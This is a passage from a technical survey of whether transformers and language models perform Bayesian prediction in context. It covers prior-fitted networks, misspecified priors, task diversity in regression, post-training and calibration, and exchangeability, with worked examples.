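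When a token appears for the first time, the sequence contains no example of what follows it. In the shared-base source, the other rows still give information about which tokens are common. At depth one, after 64 tokens, the reference predictor uses this information to predict 0.799 bits better than a uniform guess, and the transformer did 0.793 bits better. In the uniform-base source, the other rows don't help, and the transformer trained on it correctly made an almost uniform forecast.

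When a token recurs, a predictor can copy by raising the probability of whatever followed it last time. Copying helps only if the order of the tokens carries information. Feder and Urbanke trained matched pairs of networks, one on ordered sequences and the other on shuffled copies, and measured how much the ordered training helped. At depth three, after 64 tokens, the gain was 0.263 bits, compared with 0.262 for the Bayesian counterparts. At depth zero, the order is irrelevant, and both gains were slightly negative.

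These tests are more demanding than Agarwal's, which checked whether the entropy of a network's forecasts matched the exact entropy, because two forecasts can have the same entropy and still favour different outcomes. But Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". Their evidence also comes from sources with at most 64 tokens and networks with at most 26 million weights.

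Feder and Urbanke also derive predictions for language models. On text unlike its training data, a model should keep incurring extra loss however long the prompt is. If the source changes partway through the prompt, the model should adapt as slowly as a predictor that assumes no change. These predictions give the direction of each effect but not its size in bits, because nobody has specified the family and prior for natural text. Feder and Urbanke expect the correspondence to fail where the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class, as in experiments that restrict the number of training tasks.

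### Forecasts that resemble nothing in the training data

Bayesian prediction can also explain forecasts whose shape never occurred in training. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained small prior-fitted networks on simple curves with added noise. They used finite sets of curves so they could compute the exact posterior predictive.

In one experiment, every training curve was a step function, flat except for a single jump. When the context points lay along a line, the network forecast a smooth curve. Many step functions with jumps in different places fit such points about equally well, and their average rises gradually. If ten jump positions are equally probable, the average rises by a tenth of the jump's height at each one.

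Another network trained only on sine waves that had the same frequency and height but different horizontal shifts. Given points from a wave of a different frequency, it predicted an almost flat line. No shift fits these points well, so the posterior spreads over many shifts, and the peaks of some waves cancel the troughs of others.

A third network was trained on a mixture of sine waves and sloping straight lines. Its training data included no sloping waves, but when the context came from a slightly sloping wave, it forecast one. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter note that earlier work had considered this kind of generalisation impossible. The exact posterior predictive also has the shape of a sloping wave, because it averages over waves and lines.

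Such averaging has limits. When the prior contains steps up and steps down, the exact forecast for data from a bump is much flatter than the bump, even though averaging a step up with a step down can produce one. Each of those two steps misses part of the data badly, so neither gets much weight. More data does not help, because it adds more points that each step misses. A network trained on both kinds of step also made a forecast that was too flat.

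The networks also made errors of their own. On sloping waves, the eight best networks all exaggerated the height of the wave as the slope increased, probably because they shared an architecture. With more points from a sloping wave, the exact forecast moved towards a wrong curve, while the network kept the right general shape, a sloping wave, because it did not follow Bayes' rule.

### A fair coin and the wrong prior

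The background section described a prior that allows only biases of 0.3 and 0.6, applied to a fair coin. The size of the resulting error can be worked out exactly. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. If the two biases start out equally probable, then after n flips with equal numbers of heads and tails the odds are

(2 × 4/7)^(n/2) = (8/7)^(n/2)

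After 100 flips with 50 heads this is (8/7)^50, or about 800 to 1.

| Flips, half of them heads | Odds for 0.6 against 0.3 | Forecast for heads | Expected extra log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.498 | less than 0.0001 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 0.538 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 28 | 0.590 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 794 | 0.600 | 0.029 |

The forecast is best at about ten flips and gets steadily worse after that. Real flips rarely split exactly in half, though. In about 14% of runs of 100 fair flips, 44 or fewer land heads, and the odds then favour 0.3, which makes the forecast even worse. These reversals become rarer as the number of flips grows.

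With enough flips, the posterior concentrates on the bias with the smaller KL divergence from the fair coin. The divergence is 0.029 bits for a bias of 0.6 and 0.126 bits for 0.3, so each flip adds an average of 0.096 bits of evidence for 0.6 over 0.3. In *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Nagler (2023) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior predictive converges to the member of the prior's support closest to the truth in KL divergence, even when the truth is not in the support. If that member is far from the truth, more data will not make the forecast accurate.

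Trained networks make this kind of error too. Feder and Urbanke tested their coin networks on a bias of 0.4. The network trained on the uniform prior, which includes that bias, had a regret of 0.0028 bits after 256 flips, the same as exact Bayes. With the prior that allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, exact Bayes has a regret of 0.151 bits, and the network had 0.130. The network could do better than exact Bayes because the test coins did not come from the training prior. For a coin with a bias of 0.2, 40% heads in 256 flips is eight standard deviations above the mean, so the network was almost certainly never trained on such a sequence, although the prior gives it positive probability.

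A prior can also cause lasting errors in practice. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) show in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* that existing prior-fitted networks can give biased estimates of a treatment's average effect, and that more data does not remove the bias. Their calibration step helps correct it.

### Where Bayes' rule makes no prediction

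The prior that allows only coin biases of 0.3 and 0.6 excludes a fair coin, but it still gives every finite sequence of flips a positive probability. Bayes' rule therefore specifies a forecast after any sequence of a fair coin's flips, even if the forecast is bad. The posterior predictive is undefined only when the prior gives the context probability zero, and a network's output in that case can depend on chance details of its training.

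Müller, Hollmann and Hutter illustrated this with 100 small networks that differed only in their random seeds. All of them learned to label the input 0 as 0 and the input 1 as 1, but their outputs varied widely on inputs between 0 and 1, which were not in the training data. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs, so that values in between also occurred, made the networks' outputs much more consistent.

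In practice there is no sharp boundary between very improbable and impossible contexts, because a network is unlikely to see either during training. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter tested this with the prior of upward and downward steps by giving the network less and less probable contexts. The network stayed close to the exact forecast at first, then switched to nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the outcome of the most similar example. Bayes' rule still gives a forecast for the contexts where the network switched, but it no longer predicts the network's behaviour.

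The same weakness appears with more realistic priors. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) took input features from the prior of TabICL, a recent network for tables, and generated the labels with small random neural networks. This let them approximate the posterior predictive by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws many samples from the posterior. The prior-fitted network came very close to this reference, with the largest errors at table sizes that were rare in training. These were small tables when training drew sizes uniformly, and large tables when it favoured small ones.

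Hülskamp and colleagues also found that networks trained separately on the same prior disagreed in rare settings. Using larger networks did not fully remove the disagreement, though averaging the networks' forecasts helped. Disagreement is a useful warning sign when no reference predictor exists, but it cannot reveal an error that all the networks share, such as the exaggerated height of the sloping waves.

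A similar problem can arise from the wording of a language model's prompt. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of "revert", which can mean "reply" in Indian English but mostly means "undo" in a model's coding data. Suppose that training never paired the word with the task of writing a reply. Taken literally, Bayes' rule then gives that task zero weight, however many examples follow. Tong and colleagues prove that enough examples can still identify the task, assuming a suitable rule for extending the model's scores to unfamiliar instructions. The training distribution does not determine this rule, so a real model may not follow it.

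### Nagler's account without Bayes

Nagler explains prior-fitted networks without relying on Bayesian inference. The explanation starts from the puzzling fact that the first TabPFN was trained on tables of up to about 1,000 rows but kept improving when users gave it larger ones. The training objective covers only the sizes that occur in training, so Nagler sees no reason to expect Bayesian behaviour beyond them.

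On this account, a prior-fitted network is an ordinary statistical procedure with many settings. Training tunes the settings, and the "prior" is the collection of tasks on which the procedure should do well. A window smoother is a simple example. It predicts the probability of a label from the label's frequency among examples within a fixed distance of the query. If researchers choose that distance by minimising log loss on datasets drawn from a prior, the smoother meets the formal definition of a prior-fitted network, though the distance is the only setting it has for approximating a posterior.

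Nagler splits a procedure's error into variance, which comes from the particular examples it received, and bias, which remains after averaging over all the datasets it might have received. The smoother's variance shrinks as the data grow, but its bias stays the same. In a transformer, the attention weights on the examples add up to one, so each example counts for less as more are added. Nagler proves that the variance of a one-layer transformer therefore vanishes, whatever parameters it learns in training. The bias can vanish only if distant examples eventually stop affecting the forecast, and standard attention always gives them some weight.

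To test this, Nagler ran TabPFN on 500 simulated datasets with five features. The variance kept falling in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The bias fell until n reached about 1,000, the largest dataset size used in TabPFN's training, and then levelled off. When Nagler gave the network only the examples nearest to each query, the bias continued to fall, but the variance was slightly higher. Most of TabPFN's improvement on larger datasets therefore came from averaging over more examples, which does not require a posterior.

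Later work suggests a more Bayesian explanation for at least some cases. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, constructed a transformer whose layers carry out successive steps of a calculation that converges on the exact posterior mean and variance of a Gaussian process. They then trained similar networks on 64 to 128 examples and tested them on 40 to 200. Networks whose attention weights summed to one stayed close to the exact posterior predictive, while those without this normalisation failed outside the training range. The agreement can therefore extend somewhat beyond the training sizes, although the error of a network with a fixed number of layers still grew with the number of examples. Kang and colleagues caution that their construction shows what a transformer can compute, and that ordinary training may not find the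 same method.

Good accuracy is weak evidence of Bayesian inference, even if it improves with more examples, because Nagler's analysis implies that a window smoother can perform the same way. Errors specific to the prior are better evidence. When given points from a wave of an unfamiliar frequency, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter's network flattened its forecast as the posterior did, whereas a smoother with a narrow window would have followed the points. Feder and Urbanke's transformer had a regret close to 2.299 bits on relabelled tokens, and few procedures other than Bayesian prediction with the training prior would come so close to that figure.

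## Whose prior? Data, architecture and training together

The training prior is the distribution over latent tasks that generated the training sequences, and the effective prior is the one that best describes the trained network's predictions. The two can differ even in a laboratory, for example when the same tasks recur during training. The networks that agreed most closely with Bayes' rule were trained on a new latent task in almost every sequence.

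### Regression with a finite list of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to do linear regression from examples. Each latent task is a list of eight numbers, w. An example pairs a random input x, also eight numbers, with an output

y = w·x + noise

where w·x multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. The noise has variance 0.25. The network reads up to 16 examples and predicts each output from the examples before it.

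Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a standard Gaussian distribution. Each training sequence used one of these tasks, with new inputs and new noise. They scored predictions by squared error instead of log loss, so the ideal output is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, not the whole distribution.

They compared the network with two exact Bayesian predictors. The list predictor (dMMSE in the paper) knows the M training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples:

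ŵ = Σ_i a_i w_i, with a_i proportional to exp(−E_i / 2σ²)

Here E_i is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the noise variance. No predictor has a lower expected training loss. Ridge regression instead assumes that w could be anything the Gaussian might produce:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

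A one-dimensional case shows how much the list predictor and ridge regression can differ. Suppose the list contains only the slopes −1 and 2, and the user's data come from a line of slope 1. After one example with x = 1 and y = 1, the list predictor estimates a slope of 1.99, because 2 is the closer of its two options, while ridge regression estimates 0.80. After four such examples, the estimates are 2.00 and 0.94.

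With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error matched the list predictor's, low on those tasks and high on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it became much better than the list predictor on new tasks but worse on the training tasks.

Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more training sequences without adding any tasks. The extra training brought networks closer to the list predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, but closer to ridge above it, even though the list predictor has the lowest training loss. Lack of repetition doesn't obviously explain this, because even the shortest of these runs with 32,768 tasks included each task about 3,900 times.

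The threshold depends on the network and the problem. For a smaller network, with four layers instead of eight, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training four times as long did not change it. Making the smaller network deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Doubling the number of entries in w roughly doubled the threshold.

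### Non-Bayesian, or Bayesian under another prior?

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, meaning non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. The list predictor is the exact Bayesian answer under the training prior, and the network succeeds on new tasks only by departing from it. Of the general argument's five premises, the first three hold by construction, but premise 4 fails because the network does not come close to the minimiser of its training loss.

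It is equally correct to call the network Bayesian under a smoother prior, since ridge regression gives the exact posterior mean when tasks come from a Gaussian. This description could have been wrong, because the researchers specified the Gaussian before training and the ridge formula has no settings left to adjust. They also drew the task list from a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked. The networks again learned the best predictor for the distribution behind the list, which a fixed preference for Gaussians would not explain.

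Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network simply stores its tasks imprecisely. They replaced each point in the list with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width of the clouds to give the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred list predictor, so its effective prior was not just a blurred copy of its training prior.

For predicting behaviour, the terminology matters less than whether the behaviour could be worked out before examining the trained network. A researcher who knew the training program but had not seen the trained network would have computed the list predictor and been wrong about how the network behaves on new tasks.

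### Learning the general rule first

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, repeated the regression experiment and followed the networks during training. A network trained on 128 to 2,048 tasks first matched ridge regression on new tasks, then moved away from it and ended between ridge and the list predictor. They call this forgetting. It occurred with different network sizes and learning rates, and was stronger when w had more entries. They saw no forgetting with 4,096 tasks or more.

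Panwar and colleagues speculate that networks prefer simple distributions, and that a smooth Gaussian is simpler than a long list of arbitrary points. A list of two to eight tasks would be simpler still, which would explain why networks trained on so few never went through a general phase. But they ranked the distributions by simplicity after seeing the results, and the ranking can't be used to calculate when a network will switch.

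Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the idea into a formula. They studied regression, a classification task, and a version of the coin problem in which balls of several colours come from an urn. In each case they model the network's output as a blend:

forecast = s × (list predictor) + (1 − s) × (general predictor)

The general predictor uses the distribution that produced the tasks, as ridge does. The weight s depends on the number of training steps N:

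s = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), with η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the list predictor's training loss is, and ΔK is how much greater its complexity is. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs and raising the resulting sizes to a power β. The list predictor must store every task, so ΔK grows with the length of the list. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As training continues, the loss term grows and eventually outweighs the complexity term, which favours the list predictor.

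The two predictors are equally weighted when η is zero, which happens at

N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for instance, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would make the switch take four times as long. A modest increase in the number of tasks can therefore delay the switch past the end of any practical training run.

### What the formula predicts and what it fits

The two predictors, their losses and their compressed sizes can be computed without training a transformer, but Wurgaft and colleagues had to fit the constants α, β and γ to the outputs of trained networks. They used 80% of the combinations of task count and training time for fitting and held out the rest. Each fit covered 11 training runs, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks, and they repeated the fitting for 72 combinations of setting, context length, task size and network width.

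The formula predicted the networks' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 in regression, an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, and average agreement of 0.92 in classification. The weight s also correlated at 0.98 or above with a separate measure of how close each network was to the two predictors. The formula implied that the time to the switch should grow faster than the number of tasks, and it did, although the last two measured switches departed from the predicted curve.

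These results show that three constants can summarise many training runs, but they cannot be used to predict where a new kind of network will switch before anyone has trained one. In three classification conditions, the researchers also multiplied the general predictor's code size, used to estimate its complexity, by five because otherwise the formula gave the list predictor too little weight. Networks with a constant learning rate did not always complete the switch as the formula requires. Lowering the rate during training helped, but in one regression experiment the benefit largely disappeared when the initial warm-up was 5,000 steps instead of 500.

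Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only move towards ridge. In their runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors, but they approached the list predictor faster. Raventós's team had measured only the distance to ridge. Wurgaft's team expects, by extrapolation, that long enough training would produce memorisation at every task count they examined. Their formula allows an exception when the list is so long that the two predictors make nearly the same forecasts. ΔL is then close to zero, and the network may never switch to memorisation.

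Wurgaft and colleagues argue for asking under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They treat training itself as approximate Bayesian inference that favors simple predictors and uses data inefficiently. But a blend of two Bayesian predictors with fixed weights need not be Bayesian about the task in the prompt. For example, if one predictor is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.8, another uses Laplace's rule, and each has a constant weight of one half, the blend gives heads then tails a probability of 0.173 and tails then heads 0.198. No prior over biases allows that difference, because a Bayesian mixture would update the two weights after each flip. So a network that followed the formula exactly might have no effective prior over tasks in the middle of the switch.

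Other work tries to derive the change instead of fitting it. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, to calculate how the gap between training tasks and unseen tasks narrows as the number of tasks grows. The calculation assumes simplifying limits, such as an infinite amount of training data. Sequence length also matters, because memorising the list gives less of an advantage when sequences are long. In the experiments of *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the best list-based predictor was close to its final accuracy after about 100 tokens, while the best general one needed about 10,000 to become comparable.

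### The prior of a language model

None of these formulas can yet be applied to text, because nobody knows how many tasks a corpus contains. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide one into tasks or measure their diversity. A language model might treat some families of tasks as a short list of familiar cases and others as a continuous range. The regression experiments show that a transformer can do either, and that which one it does depends on more than the data.

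The training data clearly has a large influence on a network's biases. Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on curves built from waves of different frequencies. When every training curve could contain all the frequencies, a network given only two points showed no preference for any frequency. They then trained on a mixture of ten families of curves, with the lowest frequency in every family and the highest in only one. This network preferred low frequencies until it had seen enough points to identify the right ones. A smaller mixture that favoured high frequencies produced the opposite preference. Here the bias in context came from the training data, as Bayes' rule implies.

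Even so, some priors were harder for the networks to learn than others. Training on the high-frequency mixture was slower, and with ten frequencies it failed. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) reports a more direct challenge from experiments with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. Networks performed about equally well whether the training languages were mostly simple or mostly complex. Some networks trained on a single, structurally rich language did as well as networks trained on 5,000 languages.

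Developers of language models choose how often to sample from each source, such as code, books or web pages. These mixing weights change the training prior, but the effective prior may not change in proportion. Panwar and colleagues trained a network on equal numbers of dense regression tasks, in which every entry of w mattered, and sparse ones, in which only three did. The network treated all prompts as dense. The outputs of dense tasks varied more, so errors on them probably dominated the training signal. Raising the share of sparse tasks to 87% solved the problem, and so did rescaling the outputs so that both kinds varied equally.

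That experiment also shows the effect of stopping training early. The original training used a curriculum that started with easier problems. Without it, a network trained on 87% sparse tasks still treated every task as dense after 500,000 steps, but had learned both kinds by 800,000. Measuring its effective prior at 500,000 steps would have shown no sign of the sparse tasks that made up most of its data. Budgets limit how long language models train, so their training may also stop before they have learned some of the rarer tasks in their data.

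Architecture determines which predictors are easy to learn. Feder and Urbanke describe an architecture as a kind of prior over predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, and that the fitted complexity penalty fell as width increased. Tokenisation probably has a similar influence. An ideal predictor could represent the same distribution over text whether a number is one token or four, but the learning problem for a real network differs between the two cases. A number split into more tokens also contributes more terms to an average over tokens.

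### How post-training changes the forecasts

Researchers most often measure the effect of post-training through calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often answers are right. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. Exact Bayesian forecasts are calibrated on data from their own prior, but calibration is a much weaker property than being exactly Bayesian. For example, a weather forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated without using any information about that day's weather.

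*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why text prediction should encourage calibration. Suppose a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time. If we treat each answer as simply right or wrong, the excess confidence adds about 0.03 bits of log loss per question. Lowering its confidence to 60% on all such questions would remove that loss, and training on log loss should teach the model to do this if the change is easy to learn. Training on rewards does not encourage calibration in this way, though it does not rule it out.

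Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and they drew 50 answers to every question and grouped them by meaning. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were overconfident. The researchers also compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on written instructions were better calibrated than a third, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This supports their explanation, because instruction tuning still used log loss, but one family of models is a small sample.

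Evidence is mixed on whether post-training harms calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions, across model sizes and three ways of estimating uncertainty. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, found the reverse for a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on tasks such as predicting one person's opinions or the next draw from an unknown distribution. Post-training can evidently improve calibration on one set of questions and worsen it on another, so a single score does not establish that it has damaged a model's forecasts in general.

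Sorensen and colleagues chose tasks more closely related to priors, because the examples in the prompt have to override what the model would otherwise expect. They compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table counts the comparisons in which the post-trained version was significantly worse, not significantly different, or better.

| Measure | Worse | No clear difference | Better |
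|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where examples must override expectations | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Log loss on such tasks, Gemma and Qwen | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss on such tasks, Llama | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Accuracy on general ability tests | 2 | 13 | 8 |

Post-training therefore mainly harmed the ability to adopt an unfamiliar distribution from examples, not in-context learning as a whole. It degraded the probabilities more than the top answers. When the Gemma models predicted individual people's survey responses, accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but log loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10 because the post-trained model was far too sure of its choices.

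Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create very strong priors, but they did not test this against their other suggestions, such as too much practice on questions with one right answer. The explanation matters because it affects whether more examples would help. Suppose each example favours the correct task by a factor of four. If post-training cuts the prior odds of that task by a factor of 100, four more examples are enough to make up for the loss. If it instead changes what the model expects under each task, so that the examples no longer favour the correct one, adding more will not help.

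In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these effects on GINC, the synthetic mixture of five hidden Markov models that Xie and colleagues introduced. They fitted a Bayesian formula to how predictions improved with more examples. Before post-training, the fitted prior over the five sources was roughly uniform, which matches the training prior. Fine-tuning on one source moved the fitted prior sharply towards that source once there was enough data, and larger networks needed more data. DPO also changed the network's predictions within the favoured source, so a new prior alone could not explain its effect.

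This separation depends on the Bayesian formula being right. A logistic curve with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the full data slightly better, both before and after post-training. The Bayesian formula better predicted the rest of a pretrained network's curve from its first 5%. But it includes a constant that lets each example count for more or less than one full Bayesian update, so even a good fit would not show that the network performs exact Bayesian inference.

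### What "the prior" means after post-training

A common form of reinforcement learning maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from that model, the best possible policy is

p_new(answer | prompt) ∝ p_old(answer | prompt) × exp(reward / β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence, but it updates a distribution over answers rather than latent tasks, and a reward is not an observation about the world. Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the probability of A rises to 92% without any new evidence about the question. This is sensible if the system has to pick an answer, but the new probabilities are wrong as forecasts.

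A post-trained model's probabilities therefore reflect both its predictions and the outputs that training rewarded. They can also depend on who appears to be speaking. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. A Bayesian could treat the speaker as evidence, but would then have to include the speaker in the model of how the text was produced.

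Post-training can aim at a chosen prior. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned base models on a large collection of tasks. They put the examples of each task in random order and computed log loss only on the outputs. This is close to how a prior-fitted network is trained, except that the tasks come mostly from real data and the network starts as a language model. On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training collection, the resulting models had lower log loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other.

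For an ordinary post-trained model, "the prior" can only mean an effective prior, a compact description of how the model's forecasts change as examples are added to a specified kind of prompt. To be useful, a description fitted on some prompts must predict the model's forecasts on others, including prompts with more examples. Knowing the entire training corpus would not be enough to work out this description.

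## Exchangeability: when the order of the data carries no information

A researcher describing an effective prior has to decide what kind of latent task it covers. The choice is easy for most prior-fitted networks because each task produces its examples as independent draws, so their order carries no information. De Finetti's theorem shows when a predictor must have a prior of this kind, but its condition, exchangeability, does not hold for text.

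### Exchangeable and independent data

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability is the same in every order. For every length n and every reordering π of the positions,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), …, x_π(n))

Independence is a stronger condition than exchangeability. If a coin's bias is known, its flips are independent, because earlier flips do not change the forecast for the next one. If the bias is unknown, the flips are exchangeable but not independent, because each head makes another more probable. In-context learning relies on this dependence, since examples independent of the next case could not improve the forecast for it.

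*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that exchangeability is an assumption about the data, not the network. Even a permutation-invariant network can make forecasts that are not exchangeable. Suppose a network gives heads a probability of 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one head and 1/2 after one tail. A context of one flip has only one order, so these forecasts cannot violate permutation invariance. But the network gives head–tail a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and tail–head 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and exchangeability requires the two to be equal.

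*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) lists two conditions that an exchangeable predictor must meet. Its forecast cannot depend on the order of the examples in the context. The forecast must also stay the same, on average, after the predictor generates an outcome for an extra example and adds it to the context. The network above fails the second condition because its probability of heads starts at 1/2 but averages 7/12 after it generates one flip and adds it to the context.

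### De Finetti's theorem

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent draws:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ, for every n

Here π is a prior over θ, and θ determines the distribution of each draw. Bayesian statisticians usually derive forecasts from a prior, but the theorem goes from forecasts to a prior. If a predictor's forecasts for coin flips are exchangeable at every length, some prior over the coin's bias gives exactly those forecasts, even if nobody specified it.

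The observations must be independent given De Finetti's latent, whereas the whole-document latent fits any distribution. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* explains that an infinite sequence of observations completely determines De Finetti's latent. For a coin, this latent is the long-run fraction of heads. A researcher could therefore estimate an exchangeable predictor's prior by generating many long sequences from an empty context and recording the fraction of heads in each.

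The theorem requires exchangeability at every length. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2025) uses a random ordering of distinct items as a simple example of how the theorem fails at a fixed length. If the numbers 1 to 7 are randomly ordered, every order is equally probable, so the sequence is exchangeable. Yet seven independent draws from any single distribution would produce all seven numbers at most 0.6% of the time.

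The same problem can arise in a prompt, for example when a user writes two positive and two negative examples and shuffles them. The four labels are exchangeable, but after one positive label the probability that the next is positive falls from 1/2 to 1/3. In a mixture of independent draws, a positive label never lowers that probability. Shuffling therefore makes the order uninformative, but it doesn't make the examples behave like independent draws from an unknown source.

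### Text and partial exchangeability

Because word order matters in text, "Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts" applies the theorem only to larger units, such as question–answer pairs. Even these can have a meaningful order, since textbook exercises often get harder and a conversation may move from one subject to another.

A weaker condition allows some dependence on order. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, call a process partially exchangeable if two sequences have the same probability whenever they start in the same state and contain each transition the same number of times. They prove that a recurrent process, which keeps returning to its starting state, is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is partially exchangeable. The latent variable is then a table of transition probabilities instead of a single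 bias. Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, shows that a short stretch of a longer finite sequence is nearly a mixture of Markov chains, provided the longer sequence is partially exchangeable and its statistics do not drift.

Consider three strings with three As and three Bs each. AABABB and ABBAAB both start with A and contain one AA, two ABs, one BA and one BB. AAABBB has different transitions. Suppose the prior treats every row of the transition table as equally likely, independently of the other row. The exact forecast then applies Laplace's rule to the letters that followed earlier occurrences of the current letter:

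P(next is B | current is B) = (number of BBs + 1) / (number of BBs + number of BAs + 2)

This gives 2/4 for the first two strings and 3/4 for AAABBB. Laplace's rule would give 1/2 for all three if applied to the letter counts alone.

Transformers can learn this kind of prediction. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) trained them on Markov chains with a new transition table for each sequence. The networks used an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier places in the context that match the current one and predicts what followed them. When each sequence began with a special marker, the networks matched the exact forecast, including the constants added to the counts. The marker made this possible because a network can attend to it whatever the sequence contains.

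A prior over transition tables is still a poor model of text. If the next token depends on the previous two, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens needs a table with 2.5 billion rows, and a document uses very few of them. D'Angelo and colleagues also studied a more realistic prior, in which contexts with the same recent tokens have similar rows. A predictor can then fall back on shorter contexts when the full context is rare, but the exact forecast no longer has a simple formula.

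### A coin that can switch

Some sources are not even partially exchangeable. By contrast, order doesn't matter for a coin whose probability of heads is fixed at either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chance. After either HHT or THH (H for heads, T for tails), there is an 80% chance that the coin is the 0.8 one, so the probability that the next flip is heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Now suppose that the bias switches to its other value with probability 0.1 between flips. Let q be the probability that the bias is 0.8 on the coming flip, and r the same probability just after seeing a flip. The exact predictor updates them as follows:

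```
after heads:           r = 0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2(1 − q))
after tails:           r = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8(1 − q))
before the next flip:  q = 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r)
forecast for heads:    0.2 + 0.6q
```

The value of q starts at 0.5. Over the sequence HHT, it becomes 0.740, then 0.835, then 0.547. Over THH, it becomes 0.260, then 0.567, then 0.772. The table gives the resulting forecasts for heads.

| Flips so far | Fixed bias, any later flip | Switching bias, next flip | Switching bias, second flip ahead | Switching bias, tenth flip ahead |
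|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHT | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| HTH | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| THH | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

When a coin's bias can switch, a recent flip is better evidence than an old one, so the forecast depends on the order of the flips. Forecasts further ahead drift towards one half because the bias has more time to switch. The first flip and the transition counts are not enough to determine the forecast. HHTHTT and HTTHHT match on both, but the exact forecasts for heads are 0.34 and 0.47.

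Both predictors are exactly Bayesian, but each is wrong for the other's coin. After HHT, using the wrong predictor increases the expected log loss on the next flip by about 0.07 bits in either case. A language model that gives more weight to recent examples may therefore be forecasting well under a prior in which sources change, but the user's examples may come from a source that doesn't change.

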